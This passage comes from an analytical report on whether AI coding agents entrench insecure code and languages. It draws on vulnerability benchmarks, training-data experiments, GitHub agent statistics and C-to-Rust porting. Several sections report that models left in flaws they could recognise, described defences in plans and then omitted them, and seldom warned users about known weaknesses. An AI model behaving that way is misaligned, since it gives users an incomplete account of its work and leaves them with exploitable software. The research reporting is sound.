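Wu and colleagues also sorted the results by type of weakness. The table shows the functional-and-secure rate across all six agents:

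| Type of weakness | Functional and secure (%) |
|---|---|
| Memory errors | 34.3 |
| Unsafe file paths and file handling | 24.3 |
| Injection | 23.9 |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects | 19.0 |
| Missing access checks | 18.3 |
| Missing input checks | 14.6 |
| Server-side request forgery | 2.4 |
| Exposure of private information | 0.7 |

Agents did best on memory errors, although even there they failed about two times in three. A bounds check usually belongs next to the code that needs it, and careful C programmers include one without being asked. Agents did worst on weaknesses that involve rules missing from the task description. In server-side request forgery, for example, an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that only the server can reach, such as a page inside the company's network. To prevent this, the agent has to decide which addresses the server should refuse, and the code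 doesn't specify them.

C had the highest functional-and-secure rate of the seven languages in LSCBench, at 30.0%, just ahead of Python at 29.8%, while Java reached 17.8%, Go 13.9% and PHP 10.4%. This doesn't show that C is the safest choice, because nearly all the C tasks tested for memory errors, which agents handle best, while the Java, Go and PHP tasks mostly tested for harder weaknesses. When Santos de Moura and colleagues compared languages on similar weaknesses and left out the tasks specific to memory safety, C was the most vulnerable of five languages for 27 of the 32 models.

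A library's design can affect security more than the choice of model does. In one group of CWEval tasks, programs must check a signed login token, and an insecure program accepts a token signed with a method the programmer never meant to allow. This flaw appeared in 73% of working Go programs but only 4% of working Python programs. The Python library requires the programmer to list the permitted methods before it will read a token, so nearly every Python program lists them.

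LSCBench and CWEval include no Rust tasks, so they can't measure how many memory errors agents would avoid by writing Rust instead of C. That number matters more for memory safety than how well agents write C.

### What a security reminder changes

All these figures describe defaults. They don't show how secure a model's code can be when the user asks for security, and the evidence on that is mixed. Wu and colleagues repeated their test with one extra sentence, asking for code that was secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The table gives the functional-and-secure rates, in percent:

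| Model | No mention of security | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0 | 19.1 |

A one-sentence reminder had a large effect on three of the four models and hardly changed how often their code worked. These models could evidently avoid many of the flaws they left in by default. However, the reminder did little to prevent server-side request forgery or exposed information, and more than half of the tasks still failed.

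In Kabanov's study, an instruction to follow security best practice had a much smaller effect, raising the functional-and-secure rate by only 1 to 8 points on tasks in existing projects. By contrast, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* reports that a similar instruction substantially improved server applications written from scratch. Existing code may weaken the effect of such instructions, but LSCBench also uses existing projects, so that can't be the whole explanation. The studies also used different models and worded the instruction differently.

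More demanding instructions worked better in Kabanov's study. When the models first had to write a threat model, a list of likely attacks and defences, 43% to 49% of their answers were functional and secure. Adding a security review afterwards raised the share to between 47% and 56%. These steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. In several cases a model described the correct defence in its plan and then left it out of the code. Asking models to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions.

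### Comparison with human programmers

The failure rates in these tests don't measure how much of all AI-written code is vulnerable. Veracode says its results show that "nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known security vulnerabilities", but it tested only tasks in which a particular flaw was easy to make. A function that sorts a list or draws a chart usually offers no opportunity for SQL injection. The rate also depends heavily on the choice of task and method. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite one study that found exploitable vulnerabilities in at least 11% of 2,500 PHP websites written by GPT-4, and another that found vulnerabilities in at least 62% of 331,000 C programs written by nine models.

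Lock-in depends on how AI-written code compares with existing code, which these tests don't measure. In the model from the second section, AI-written code increases the insecure share of the corpus only if it is insecure more often than the existing code. If a model joins strings in 16% of database queries, roughly the failure rate in Veracode's October results, it raises the insecure share when people do so in 5% of comparable queries and lowers it when they do so in 40%. Veracode asserts that joined strings are far more common than parameterised queries in the public code that models learn from. If that is true, models already write the safer version more often than the programmers they learned from.

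Direct comparisons with people are scarce. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 participants completed five short security-related tasks, and those with an AI assistant often wrote less secure code than those without. Santos de Moura and colleagues add that participants with the assistant were more confident that their code was secure. But the study dates from 2023, its tasks were small, and it did not compare people against an agent working alone.

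LSCBench allows only an unfair comparison between agents and human programmers. Each task comes from a place where programmers had left a vulnerability, so their original code would score zero on the security tests. Claude Fable 5's score of 25.1% means it avoided the flaw in about a quarter of these cases. The benchmark leaves out places where programmers got security right and an agent might have got it wrong, so it can't show which of them writes safer code overall. To find out, researchers would need to give both the same ordinary requests, without mentioning security, and attack the resulting code in the same way.

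## Whether vulnerable patterns come from the training data

Public code contains many insecure programs, and models that learn from it write insecure code by default. This doesn't prove that one causes the other. At least four explanations are possible, and each makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The flaw is common in the corpus. | Changing its corpus share changes how often the model writes it. |
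| The prompt or the surrounding code invites the flaw. | The same model does the same task more safely when the code around it is safe. |
| The model lacks information, such as where an input comes from or which users have permission. | Supplying the information prevents the flaw, but a general request for secure code does not. |
| Training rewarded working code without checking that it was safe. | The model can recognise the flaw and avoid it on request, but leaves it in by default. |

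Several of these explanations can be true of the same flaw. The influence of the training corpus is also hard to separate completely from that of the surrounding code, because a model may have learned to copy nearby mistakes from projects that repeat their own. But the difference matters for lock-in, because insecure code added to the corpus can only affect suggestions once a new model is trained on it, whereas an unsafe function in a project can influence the next addition the same day.

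### Insecure code in training corpora

*Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) used a static analyser to check 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack. The analyser flagged 5% of them, mostly for poor coding practice. About a fifth of the flagged functions, or roughly 1% of the total, had a security problem. SQL injection and outdated cryptography such as MD5 were among the five most common security problems. *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) used a different analyser on 113,811 Python functions from an older collection and flagged about 6%, including some for web requests that merely lacked a time limit.

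Even with these low percentages, a large share of the database queries in the training data could be unsafe. Suppose that 2% of functions query a database and half of those build the query by joining strings. Only 1% of all functions would then be open to SQL injection, but a model that copied the corpus faithfully would join strings in half of its queries. Neither study reports the more relevant figure, which is the vulnerable share among functions that do the same task.

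### Changing the training data

Improta and colleagues also tested whether cleaner data leads to cleaner output. They further trained one copy of a small open model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, on all 4.4 million functions, and a second copy on the same functions minus the flagged ones and those with syntax errors. Each copy wrote the same 551,641 functions. The analyser flagged 5.85% of the first copy's functions and 2.16% of the second's, while their scores on a standard test of working code were almost equal. In one case the first copy used MD5 and the second used SHA-256, a safer hash function.

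The effect on security was smaller than these figures suggest. Going by the published totals, the first copy produced about 5,000 security problems and the second about 2,800, a 45% drop, compared with 71% for all other problems. This is probably because both copies had already been pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, and the extra training could only partly override what they had learned. The researchers used the same analyser to clean the data and grade the output, so the second copy may still produce flaws that the analyser can't detect.

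Xia and Alalfi ran a similar experiment with five prompts, and they call their evidence weak. Most of the output was too broken to judge, but the answers to the database prompt could be compared. The model trained on everything inserted the username into the query text, while the model trained on filtered code used a placeholder, as in a parameterised query. Both answers needed repairs before they would run.

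Improta and colleagues describe a third experiment, by Cotroneo and others, which varied the share of vulnerable examples in training sets of fewer than 700 functions. Vulnerable output grew more than proportionally, which would fit amplification. However, the experiment was meant to imitate an attacker who plants bad examples, and results from such small sets are weak evidence about ordinary training.

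These experiments are good evidence that the prevalence of a flaw in the training data can affect a model's output. They don't show how much of the insecure code from current commercial models is due to that data, since those models go through much more pretraining and post-training.

### Known flaws and their fixes

*Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) tested Copilot on 153 real vulnerabilities from C and C++ projects. The researchers cut each file off just before the vulnerable lines and accepted Copilot's top suggestion. Copilot reproduced the original flaw in 33.3% of cases and the later fix in 25.5%. In the other 41.2% it wrote different code, which the researchers did not check for other flaws.

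The results varied by type of weakness and year of publication. For improper input validation, Copilot sometimes reproduced the flaw but never wrote the fix, while for integer overflow it wrote the fix more often than the flaw. Copilot wrote the fix for 16% of the vulnerabilities published in 2017 and 41% of those from 2019, but the rate at which it reproduced flaws hardly changed.

Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities. But their comparison, like LSCBench's, was unfair to the humans because it only used cases where programmers had made the mistake. The researchers also couldn't see Copilot's training data, so they didn't know whether Copilot had learned from the flawed code, the fix or both.

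Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Model See, Model Do?* by testing small open models trained on the 2024 version of The Stack. They searched the corpus for the buggy and fixed versions of 16,899 one-line Java bugs. The corpus contained neither version for 67% of the bugs, only the fix for 14%, only the bug for 7%, and both for 13%. The models reproduced the bug most often when the corpus contained only the bug, but they wrote the bug more often than the fix even when it contained only the fix.

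Memorising particular bugs is therefore only part of the explanation. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the bugs look natural because programmers wrote them and reviewers often missed them. A type of mistake can also be common in the training data even if a given example is absent, so the result counts against word-for-word copying more than against an effect of frequency. These were ordinary bugs, not selected as security flaws, and every case again involved a human mistake.

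*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that up to 82.61% of the bugs a model produced were identical to historical ones. It attributes the matches to memorisation, but a model and a programmer can independently make the same mistake in a short line of code.

*Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) reports a path traversal flaw in many GitHub projects. When its researchers asked popular chatbots to write the kind of code where it occurs, 76 of the 80 answers had the flaw. The corpus explanation predicts this result, but the experiment didn't test a flaw that is as easy to make but rare on GitHub. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), three models given the same tasks made largely the same mistakes. Similar training data could cause this, but so could prompts that left out the same requirements.

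### Copying from nearby code

The clearest causal evidence concerns surrounding code, which researchers can change without retraining the model. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* used 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, in which agents had to fill in missing code. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained a safety check or lacked it. When it lacked the check, the share of solutions that compiled and resisted a known attack was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also did worse when the check was missing. Each model's training was the same in both conditions, so the training data can't explain the difference between the conditions.

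The effect was smaller when agents wrote a new web application beside unrelated ones, with an average gap of 7.8 points between safe and unsafe neighbours. Flaws in the neighbours that could not occur in the new application made little consistent difference, so the agents seem to have copied particular patterns rather than general carelessness. An instruction to follow the project's existing style increased both the harm from unsafe neighbours and the benefit from safe ones.

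*SoK* (2025) found no such effect when it showed models single functions in either a vulnerable or a repaired version. Those functions may have been less useful as templates than similar code in the same project.

In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of copying unsafe code from the effect of lacking information. They removed the code at 144 known vulnerabilities in 51 projects and asked six models to rewrite it, varying only which other parts of the project each model saw. Adding one unsafe example raised the share of working but exploitable programs by 6.3 percentage points, even when the correct safeguard was also visible. Adding irrelevant code of the same length raised it by 0.6 points.

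Missing information had a larger effect. The table gives the functional-and-secure rate, in percent, when models saw only the file they were editing and when they also saw the relevant safeguards and the path that untrusted input takes through the program:

| Type of weakness | File only | With safeguards and input path |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 16.2 | 26.2 |
| Injection | 13.4 | 28.0 |
| Access control | 2.0 | 17.6 |

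The medical records program OpenEMR illustrates how heavily access control can depend on other files. Any logged-in user could amend a patient's record because the page for amendments didn't check for the right permission, whose name appeared only in another file. Models given only the page they were editing produced no secure solutions in 18 attempts. When given the relevant code, they produced 12, and four of the failures checked the permission only after processing the request.

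Agents can search a whole project for such rules, but in this study they saw the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. About 71% of their searches concerned what the code should do, and 9% concerned security. Even when the relevant code was supplied, 37.5% of all answers worked but were exploitable.

### Reminders, self-review and reasoning

If a model writes much safer code after a general request for security, it must already have been able to write the safe version. The best example is the LSCBench reminder described earlier, which produced large gains in three of four models. Wu and colleagues report that, with the reminder, those three models succeeded about half the time on memory errors, file paths and unsafe loading of stored objects. The reminder failed on server-side request forgery and exposed information, which fits the missing-information explanation.

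Other tests found smaller gains. In Yu and colleagues' study, a security reminder raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure by 1.3 percentage points. It also reduced the share that worked at all, because some of the added checks rejected legitimate input. *RealSec-bench* (2026) reports that security guidelines raised DeepSeek-V3's share of working and secure programs from 4.8% to 8.6%, but cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share of working programs from 16.2% to 9.5%. The type of model may explain some of this variation. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reports that a reminder in BaxBench helped models that reason before answering but not others.

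A small gain is hard to interpret, because the model might not have learned the safe pattern, might lack information about the project, or might follow nearby code instead of the instruction. The C and C++ experiment supports the third explanation. With a reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every attempt when the nearby code was safe, but in only 68% when that code was unsafe. The model could evidently do all the tasks securely, but the unsafe examples still caused failures.

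Specific instructions seem to work better than general ones. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) tested code for login systems. Simply asking for secure code brought modest and uneven gains, while a prompt based on NIST guidelines helped every model. Having the models revise their code against those guidelines helped further.

Models can also find many of their own mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs that an automatic solver had proved vulnerable, and identified the problem in 70. In the C and C++ experiment, three agents identified the specific flaw in an average of 69.9% of reviews when asked only about bugs. Before being asked, the agents had rarely warned the user, and GPT-6 Astra never had. The reviews covered only flawed programs, so they don't show how often the models would report flaws in safe code.

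Generated code sometimes includes a warning that it is insecure. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes a model that wrote an unsafe program and added the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!"

In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) found a similar distinction inside small open models. They showed the models pairs of programs that differed mainly in security, recorded the models' internal activity as lists of numbers, and subtracted the average for the insecure programs from the average for the secure ones. The resulting direction, *v*, separated safe code from unsafe code. When they added a multiple of *v* to a model's activity while it wrote a database query, the model used placeholders, and when they subtracted it, the model joined strings. The same model could therefore produce both patterns, and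 a small internal change was enough to switch between them.

Extra reasoning has produced only modest gains in some tests. For code that configures servers and networks, *Compared to What?* (2026) found 13.2% fewer flaws for a given amount of code when models used their built-in reasoning mode. Telling them to think step by step had no clear effect. The models reasoned very little in the built-in mode, though, writing a median of 29 tokens on simple tasks. The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. *SecPI* (2026) found that better reasoning about security correlated with safer code, but this doesn't prove that the reasoning made the code safer.

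### Rewards for working code

If training had rewarded only working code, one would expect a model to leave in flaws that it can recognise. But the corpus explanation predicts much the same behaviour, because ordinary programming requests resemble different training examples than requests for secure code and reviews of vulnerable code do. A limited literature search found no experiment that tested the reward explanation directly.

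Under the post-training formula from the first section, rewarding working code doesn't change the odds of the safe version if safe and unsafe versions pass the tests equally often. It can lower those odds if safe code fails more often, for example because a check is too strict and rejects legitimate input. Suppose a model starts by writing the safe version 30% of the time, and safe programs pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 95%. If each pass earns a reward of 1 and the penalty strength β is 0.05, the odds of the safe version shrink by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, and the model then writes it only 14% of the time. These numbers are invented, but Yu and colleagues found that a security reminder led some models to reject legitimate input.

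Researchers could test the explanation by giving copies of one pretrained model the same post-training tasks, rewarding some copies for working code and others for working code that also resists attack. The difference in security would show how much the choice of reward matters.

### Differences between weaknesses

SQL injection is evidence against the simplest version of the corpus explanation, in which models simply repeat common mistakes from their training data. Textbooks and public projects built database commands by joining strings for decades, and the resulting flaw is still among the most common in Improta and colleagues' data. Yet current models avoid it in most tests.

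One reply is that safe examples of database queries have also become common. Tutorials now teach parameterised queries, and many web frameworks use them automatically. Training corpora also contain many warnings about SQL injection, which may teach a model more than the code alone. By contrast, few programmers remove line breaks before writing to a log, and log injection attracts less attention. If the training data reflects these differences, it could explain why models usually get database queries right and log entries wrong. Checking this would require counting safe and unsafe examples in similar code, year by year.

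The model also needs less information to write a safe database query. A parameterised query is safe wherever its values come from, so the model can always use one, but correct access control requires information about who should have permission. This could explain much of the difference between SQL injection and access-control weaknesses, even if safe and unsafe examples were equally common. It explains log injection less well, since a programmer could remove line breaks from every value without knowing its source.

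Comparisons between weaknesses are therefore evidence against simple copying, but they can't measure the effect of the training data, because a database query, a log entry and a permission check differ in too many other ways.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would be to train several models on corpora that differ only in how common one flaw is. Database queries built by joining strings would be a good choice, since software could convert many of them to parameterised queries and back without changing how they handle ordinary input. Researchers could create versions of an open corpus in which 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% of the queries are built this way.

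They would then pretrain several small models from scratch on each version, to average out random variation between training runs. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of links between training data and flawed output, describes an experiment of this kind for code that fails to compile. Removing the broken code while keeping the training setup the same led to more correct output, so the method is practical, at least for small models.

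The finished models would receive ordinary programming requests that don't mention security, and the researchers would attack the resulting programs. If *s* is the share of joined queries in the corpus and *p* is their share in the output, the results could be fitted to

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *g* log(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

The exponent *g* is the amplification exponent from the second section. If it is zero, the corpus share makes no difference. The constant *a* represents anything that favours one version regardless of its share, such as a reward for secure code.

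For example, suppose the models join strings in 50% of their queries when the corpus share is 50%, and in 94% when it is 80%. Then *a* is zero and *g* is about 2. If the output rates were 12% and 68% instead, *g* would still be about 2, but *a* would be about −2. The models would be just as sensitive to the corpus share, but something else would be making them safer.

The researchers should measure the models before and after identical post-training, because post-training might remove most of the corpus's effect. They should also repeat the experiment with and without the tutorials that warn about SQL injection, and then with another flaw, such as log injection. If *g* fell close to zero after ordinary post-training, removing unsafe queries from the corpus would do little to make the code that users receive safer.

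## Whether AI-written code shapes the next corpus

Lock-in also requires that what models write changes the corpus that later models learn from. For that to happen, a model's default must pass through several steps, and researchers know much more about the early ones than the late ones:

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The model writes its default | Measured in controlled tests |
| A programmer accepts it | GitHub counts the changes that agents start, but the count doesn't show which patterns programmers keep |
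| The code reaches a public repository | Measured roughly, because software can't reliably recognise AI-written code |
| The code enters the next corpus and changes its shares | Inferred |

### How much new code models write

Programmers on GitHub usually propose a change to a project by opening a pull request, which others can review, revise, reject or merge. GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), describes a record year of growth. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Agents opened about six times as many pull requests in September as in March.

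These figures imply that pull requests without a detected agent also increased, from about 90 million in March to roughly 150 million in September. Agents seem to have added to programmers' output more than they replaced it, although some of the 150 million probably came from agents that GitHub failed to detect.

The 40% is the share of pull requests whose first draft came from an agent, not the share of code. People may then rewrite or reject those drafts. The figure leaves out pull requests in which a programmer used a model without a detectable agent, so GitHub treats it as a minimum for agent use. Agents' pull requests are probably not unusually small, since 87% of them change several files, compared with 79% of the rest. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026) adds that GitHub did not attribute the increase to any one cause and that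 the figures don't measure the quality of the software.

The totals also generally include private repositories, which can't be part of a public corpus. In 2025, 81.5% of contributions on GitHub were to private repositories, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*. Agents' share of public code could be well below 40% if they do most of their work inside companies, or higher if they mostly build hobby projects.

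Contributions to public projects rose from 1.12 billion in the 2025 report to 2.5 billion in the 2026 report. The newest large open corpus, the latest version of The Stack, dates from August 2025, before most of this growth, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the agents' work will reach the next corpus.

### AI-written files in popular projects

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, tried to identify AI-written code directly. They collected every file that changed in GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories between January 2022 and mid-2025. These projects are useful to study because a training corpus filtered by stars would include them. The detector combined five existing programs for recognising AI-written text. If the most precise program gave at least 90% confidence that a model had written a file, the detector labelled the file AI-written. Otherwise, it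 took a vote of all five, counting the most precise program's vote twice.

The share of files that the detector flagged as AI-written ranged from 25% in Java to 45% in TypeScript and C#, with C at 27%. Wang and colleagues suggest that programmers are more cautious with AI in systems where mistakes have serious consequences.

The detector is too inaccurate to support these figures. The researchers tested it on about 40,000 files written by people between 2008 and 2010 and the same number written by 11 models for the study. It classified 71.8% of the files correctly. Its scores imply that it recognised about 72% of the AI-written files but also flagged about 29% of the human-written ones. If it made the same errors on GitHub, a language with no AI-written files would appear to have about 29%, which is more than the share reported for C or Java.

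There is a standard correction for such errors. If *x* is the true share, the detector should flag 0.286(1 − *x*) + 0.722*x* of the files. Solving for *x* gives:

| Language | Flagged as AI-written (%) | Corrected estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 45.4 | 39 |
| C# | 45.4 | 38 |
| JavaScript | about 33 | about 10 |
| C | 27.3 | below zero |
| Java | 25.4 | below zero |

The detector's error rate must vary between projects. It flagged only about 4% of files in the ten repositories with the lowest rates, so it can't have wrongly flagged 29% of the files there. Its error rate may vary between languages too, and the gap between TypeScript and C may be partly or wholly an error. The human-written test files covered ten languages, but not TypeScript or C.

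The results over time are also hard to believe. By one of the study's measures, AI contributed 60% to 68% throughout 2022, but Copilot was still in preview for the first half of the year and ChatGPT didn't come out until 30 November. Most of those contributions must have been false positives.

Wang and colleagues also ran the detector on more than 7,000 code changes linked to publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. It attributed over 75% of the vulnerabilities to people. The remaining share is smaller than the detector's false-alarm rate in the test, so these results can't show that AI-written code caused many of the vulnerabilities. In every language, AI's share of new vulnerabilities was larger than its share of fixes, by 0.4 percentage points in Rust, 2.5 in C and 7.6 in C#. The study's timeline conflicts with this, because it shows AI with a larger share of fixes than of new vulnerabilities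 throughout 2022 and for most of 2023.

The detector attributed 50.7% of CWE-1236 cases and 43.1% of CWE-916 cases to AI, the two highest shares in a long list of weakness classes. The paper gives both classes the wrong names. In MITRE's catalogue, CWE-1236 covers exported data that a spreadsheet program would run as a formula, and CWE-916 covers ways of storing passwords that make them too easy to guess. False alarms alone probably don't explain shares this high, but a class with few cases can reach the top of such a list by chance.

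Wang and colleagues report nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects and attribute it to shared models. This is the most relevant claim for lock-in because it would be an example of the loop's third step. However, programmers have long copied flawed files between projects, as Jahanshahi and Mockus found in The Stack, and a detector this weak can't show whether copying or shared models caused the similarity.

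The 27% is a share of C files, so even with better detection it wouldn't show whether models are making C more or less common relative to Rust.

### TypeScript and the convenience loop

The best-known argument that AI is already changing which languages people use concerns TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that lets programmers declare what kind of data each variable holds. If a variable is declared as text, the compiler rejects code that uses it as a number. In August 2025 TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub, ahead of Python and JavaScript.

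GitHub attributes much of TypeScript's popularity to AI, through what it calls a "convenience loop". A model makes fewer mistakes when types limit what it can write, so programmers find TypeScript easy to use with AI and choose it again. GitHub adds that 80% of its new users try Copilot within a week, so AI now shapes many beginners' idea of what is easy. GitHub also warns that such patterns are hard to reverse once they set in.

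This loop depends on programmers' habits, so it could operate even if nobody trained a model on new code. Evidence that AI draws people to TypeScript would therefore support the second link in the chain, from defaults to adoption, but not the third.

TypeScript's rise also has other explanations. Krill reports in the trade publication InfoWorld that popular web frameworks now set up new projects in TypeScript by default. A programmer who accepts that default adds to TypeScript's count whether or not they use a model. TypeScript was also climbing before code models arrived. GitHub ranked it seventh in 2019 and fourth in 2020, and the first preview of Copilot came out in 2021.

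The languages that models choose by default don't explain the rise well. In tests by Twist and colleagues, models from early 2025 or earlier used Python in at least 90% of tasks that didn't specify a language. If programmers had adopted this default, Python should have pulled further ahead. GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* reports that nearly half of new AI projects in 2025 were mainly in Python, so a language evidently doesn't need strict types to be popular in that field.

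GitHub's contributor counts don't fit strict lock-in either, in which the most common language always gains share. Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub’s #1 Programming Language in 2025* reports that the number of contributors grew over the year by 66% for TypeScript, 48% for Python and 25% for JavaScript. These rates imply that TypeScript had about 1.6 million contributors a year earlier, and the other two roughly 1.7 million each. TypeScript was the smallest of the three, but it grew fastest and finished about 42,000 contributors ahead of Python.

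But moving from JavaScript to TypeScript is one of the easiest switches in programming. Most JavaScript is already valid TypeScript, the two use the same libraries, and a team can convert a project one file at a time. The rise of TypeScript is good evidence that a large stock of older code doesn't stop a newer language when switching is easy. It is weak evidence about C, because moving from C to Rust takes far more work. Switching to TypeScript also does little for security, because both languages are memory-safe and TypeScript's compiler accepts a database command made by joining strings.

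Rust is a better test of GitHub's argument because it has strict types and a demanding compiler, so it should benefit if AI removes the extra effort of using difficult languages. A limited search found no 2026 figures for Rust from GitHub or Stack Overflow, but two rankings show no surge. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026), which combines GitHub activity with Stack Overflow discussion, ranked Rust 20th in the first quarter of 2026, behind C++ (joint seventh) and C (tenth), and noted that its top 20 had changed little in recent years. Slashdot's *Rust Leaves Top 10 in TIOBE Index, Making Room for Go* (2026) reports that Rust was in the top ten of TIOBE's ranking, which relies on search-engine results, until Go replaced it in November 2026.

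Neither ranking measures how much code people write in each language, and use of Rust can grow even if its rank stays the same or falls. RedMonk also ranked TypeScript only sixth, months after TypeScript led GitHub's count, so RedMonk's method may miss recent changes or count something different. The rankings are weak evidence that Rust has stalled, but they are evidence against a rapid shift to it.

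Better data may come from Stack Overflow, which plans to release the full results of the survey reported in *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). More than 30,000 people answered questions about both the technologies they use and their use of AI. Researchers could compare the languages used by heavy users of agents with those used by other people in similar jobs. Any difference would still be a correlation, since people who like new tools may be more likely to try both agents and Rust.

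GitHub's own figures have become harder to check from outside. According to *GitHub Language Trends*, a project by a developer who publishes as guenhter, the company removed language information from its public record of events in October 2025. The project tracks languages independently, but it excludes accounts with "bot" in their names, known automation tools such as Copilot, and anyone with more than 1,000 events in a month. These exclusions make sense for measuring what people do, but they leave out much of what agents do.

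### From public code to the next corpus

If AI-written code reaches public repositories in large amounts, its effect on the next corpus depends on how much of that corpus is new, how much of the new code models wrote, and how their code differs from what programmers would have written. In the earlier example, models join strings in 16% of database queries. Suppose a fifth of the next corpus is new and models write half of that. Their code lowers the insecure share by 2.4 percentage points if programmers would have joined strings 40% of the time, and raises it by 1.1 points if programmers would have done so only 5% of the time. Either effect is small for one generation of models, though it could build up over several.

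Filtering the corpus weakens the loop further. A ten-star filter excludes most projects that people build quickly with an agent, and it delays the effect of projects that do become popular, since they need time to collect stars. But it doesn't exclude AI-written code in popular projects, and agents now work on those too.

Deduplication, which removes copies and near-copies of files, should remove a larger share of models' code than of programmers' code if models keep writing almost the same file. Suppose a collection has 400 different files by programmers and 600 by models, and the 600 are so alike that only 50 remain after deduplication. The models' share drops from 60% to 11%. Deduplication works less well on small patterns. Two agents can write different programs that contain the same unsafe query, and deduplication that compares whole files will keep both. It also removes repeated safe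 code as readily as repeated unsafe code.

A model developer could avoid AI-written code almost completely by using only code from before 2021. However, that corpus would contain the old mistakes and none of the functions introduced since, and its share of Rust would be lower than today's. For deprecated interfaces, AI-written code that uses the current function is better training material than human-written code that uses the old one.

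Licensed data has a similar drawback. Companies can buy private code or other technical material that was never in a public repository, and Stack Overflow advertises "decades of verified, technical knowledge" to AI developers. Such material reduces the influence of recent model output. But advice from 2010 may recommend a function or an encryption method that is now unsafe, and votes from that time don't show whether the advice is still sound.

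### Synthetic data and automatic rewards

Synthetic data, which AI developers have a model write for training, can shorten and strengthen the feedback loop. The model's default choices enter the next corpus without any programmer accepting them or any project publishing them, so a developer who excluded every AI-written file on GitHub could still pass them on to the next model.

The effect depends on what the developer asks the model to write. In the illustrative model from the second section, with an insecure share of 80% and an amplification exponent of 2, the code model builds queries by joining strings 94% of the time. If its unfiltered output makes up 30% of the next corpus, the insecure share rises to 84%. If the developer instead has the model use parameterised queries in all of that output, the share falls to 56%, and the next model joins strings 62% of the time. These numbers are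 invented, but they show how a developer could change a default within one generation, much faster than programmers could by changing what they publish.

Synthetic data can also raise the share of a language that few people use. Translating C programs into Rust, for example, would give a model more Rust to learn from even before companies adopt the language. But the translation may keep flaws that don't depend on the language, and a literal translation can add Rust that relies on `unsafe` blocks to the corpus.

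Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training with automatic rewards, also weakens the influence of the corpus. If the reward comes from a compiler and tests, code that calls a removed function such as pandas' `append` fails however often that function appeared in the corpus. A model can likewise practice Rust against its compiler regardless of how much Rust people have published, as long as the model's developer has built a training environment for it.

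This kind of training can add more of a model's default code to the training data, including flaws that the tests don't detect. Developers often save a model's successful attempts as examples for later models. Suppose a model joins strings in 70% of its attempts, and those programs pass the tests 95% of the time, while programs with parameterised queries pass 90% of the time. Then 71% of the saved examples join strings, so one round changes very little. But if the developer generates the attempts at a temperature of 0.5, the model joins strings in about 84% of them, and the share among saved examples rises to about 85%. A later model trained mainly on these examples would start out more likely to join strings than the first model was.

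Companies that run coding assistants can also shorten the loop by training on which suggestions their users keep. This restores human judgement, but a user who looks up Maria with the unsafe query and gets the right record will probably keep the query.

The leading developers don't publish their training data, so it is unknown how much AI-written public code has influenced even the models already in use. As synthetic data and automatic rewards make up more of training, the code on GitHub becomes a poorer guide to what the next model will write.

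## Rewriting old code in safer languages

Much of the world's C would stay in C even if every model preferred Rust, because replacing existing programs is expensive. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. Costs this high can keep a technology in use regardless of its share of the training data. If AI makes it much cheaper to rewrite programs in another language, this part of the lock-in weakens.

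### How an AI-assisted port works

Programmers could convert C to Rust automatically before they used language models for it. C2Rust does this by fixed rules, and the new program behaves like the old one. But *C2SaferRust* (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) reports that the result relies heavily on `unsafe` Rust, where the compiler can't guarantee memory safety. Wallach gives the example of a C program that greets the user by name. C2Rust turns its three lines into more than 30, most of the work happens in `unsafe` code, and the program still crashes if the user gives no name.

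A language model can write the short version that a Rust programmer would write, but it makes mistakes. A port therefore surrounds the model with checks:

1. The model translates a piece of the old program, such as a function or a file.
2. The Rust compiler checks the result, and the model revises it until it compiles.
3. Software runs the old and new versions on the same inputs, and the model gets a report of any differences.
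4. People, often with help from other models, review the code for mistakes that the tests missed.

Rust's compiler is particularly useful here because it reports memory errors before the program runs. Take these four lines:

```rust
let name = String::from("Maria");
let shown = &name;
drop(name);
println!("{shown}");
```

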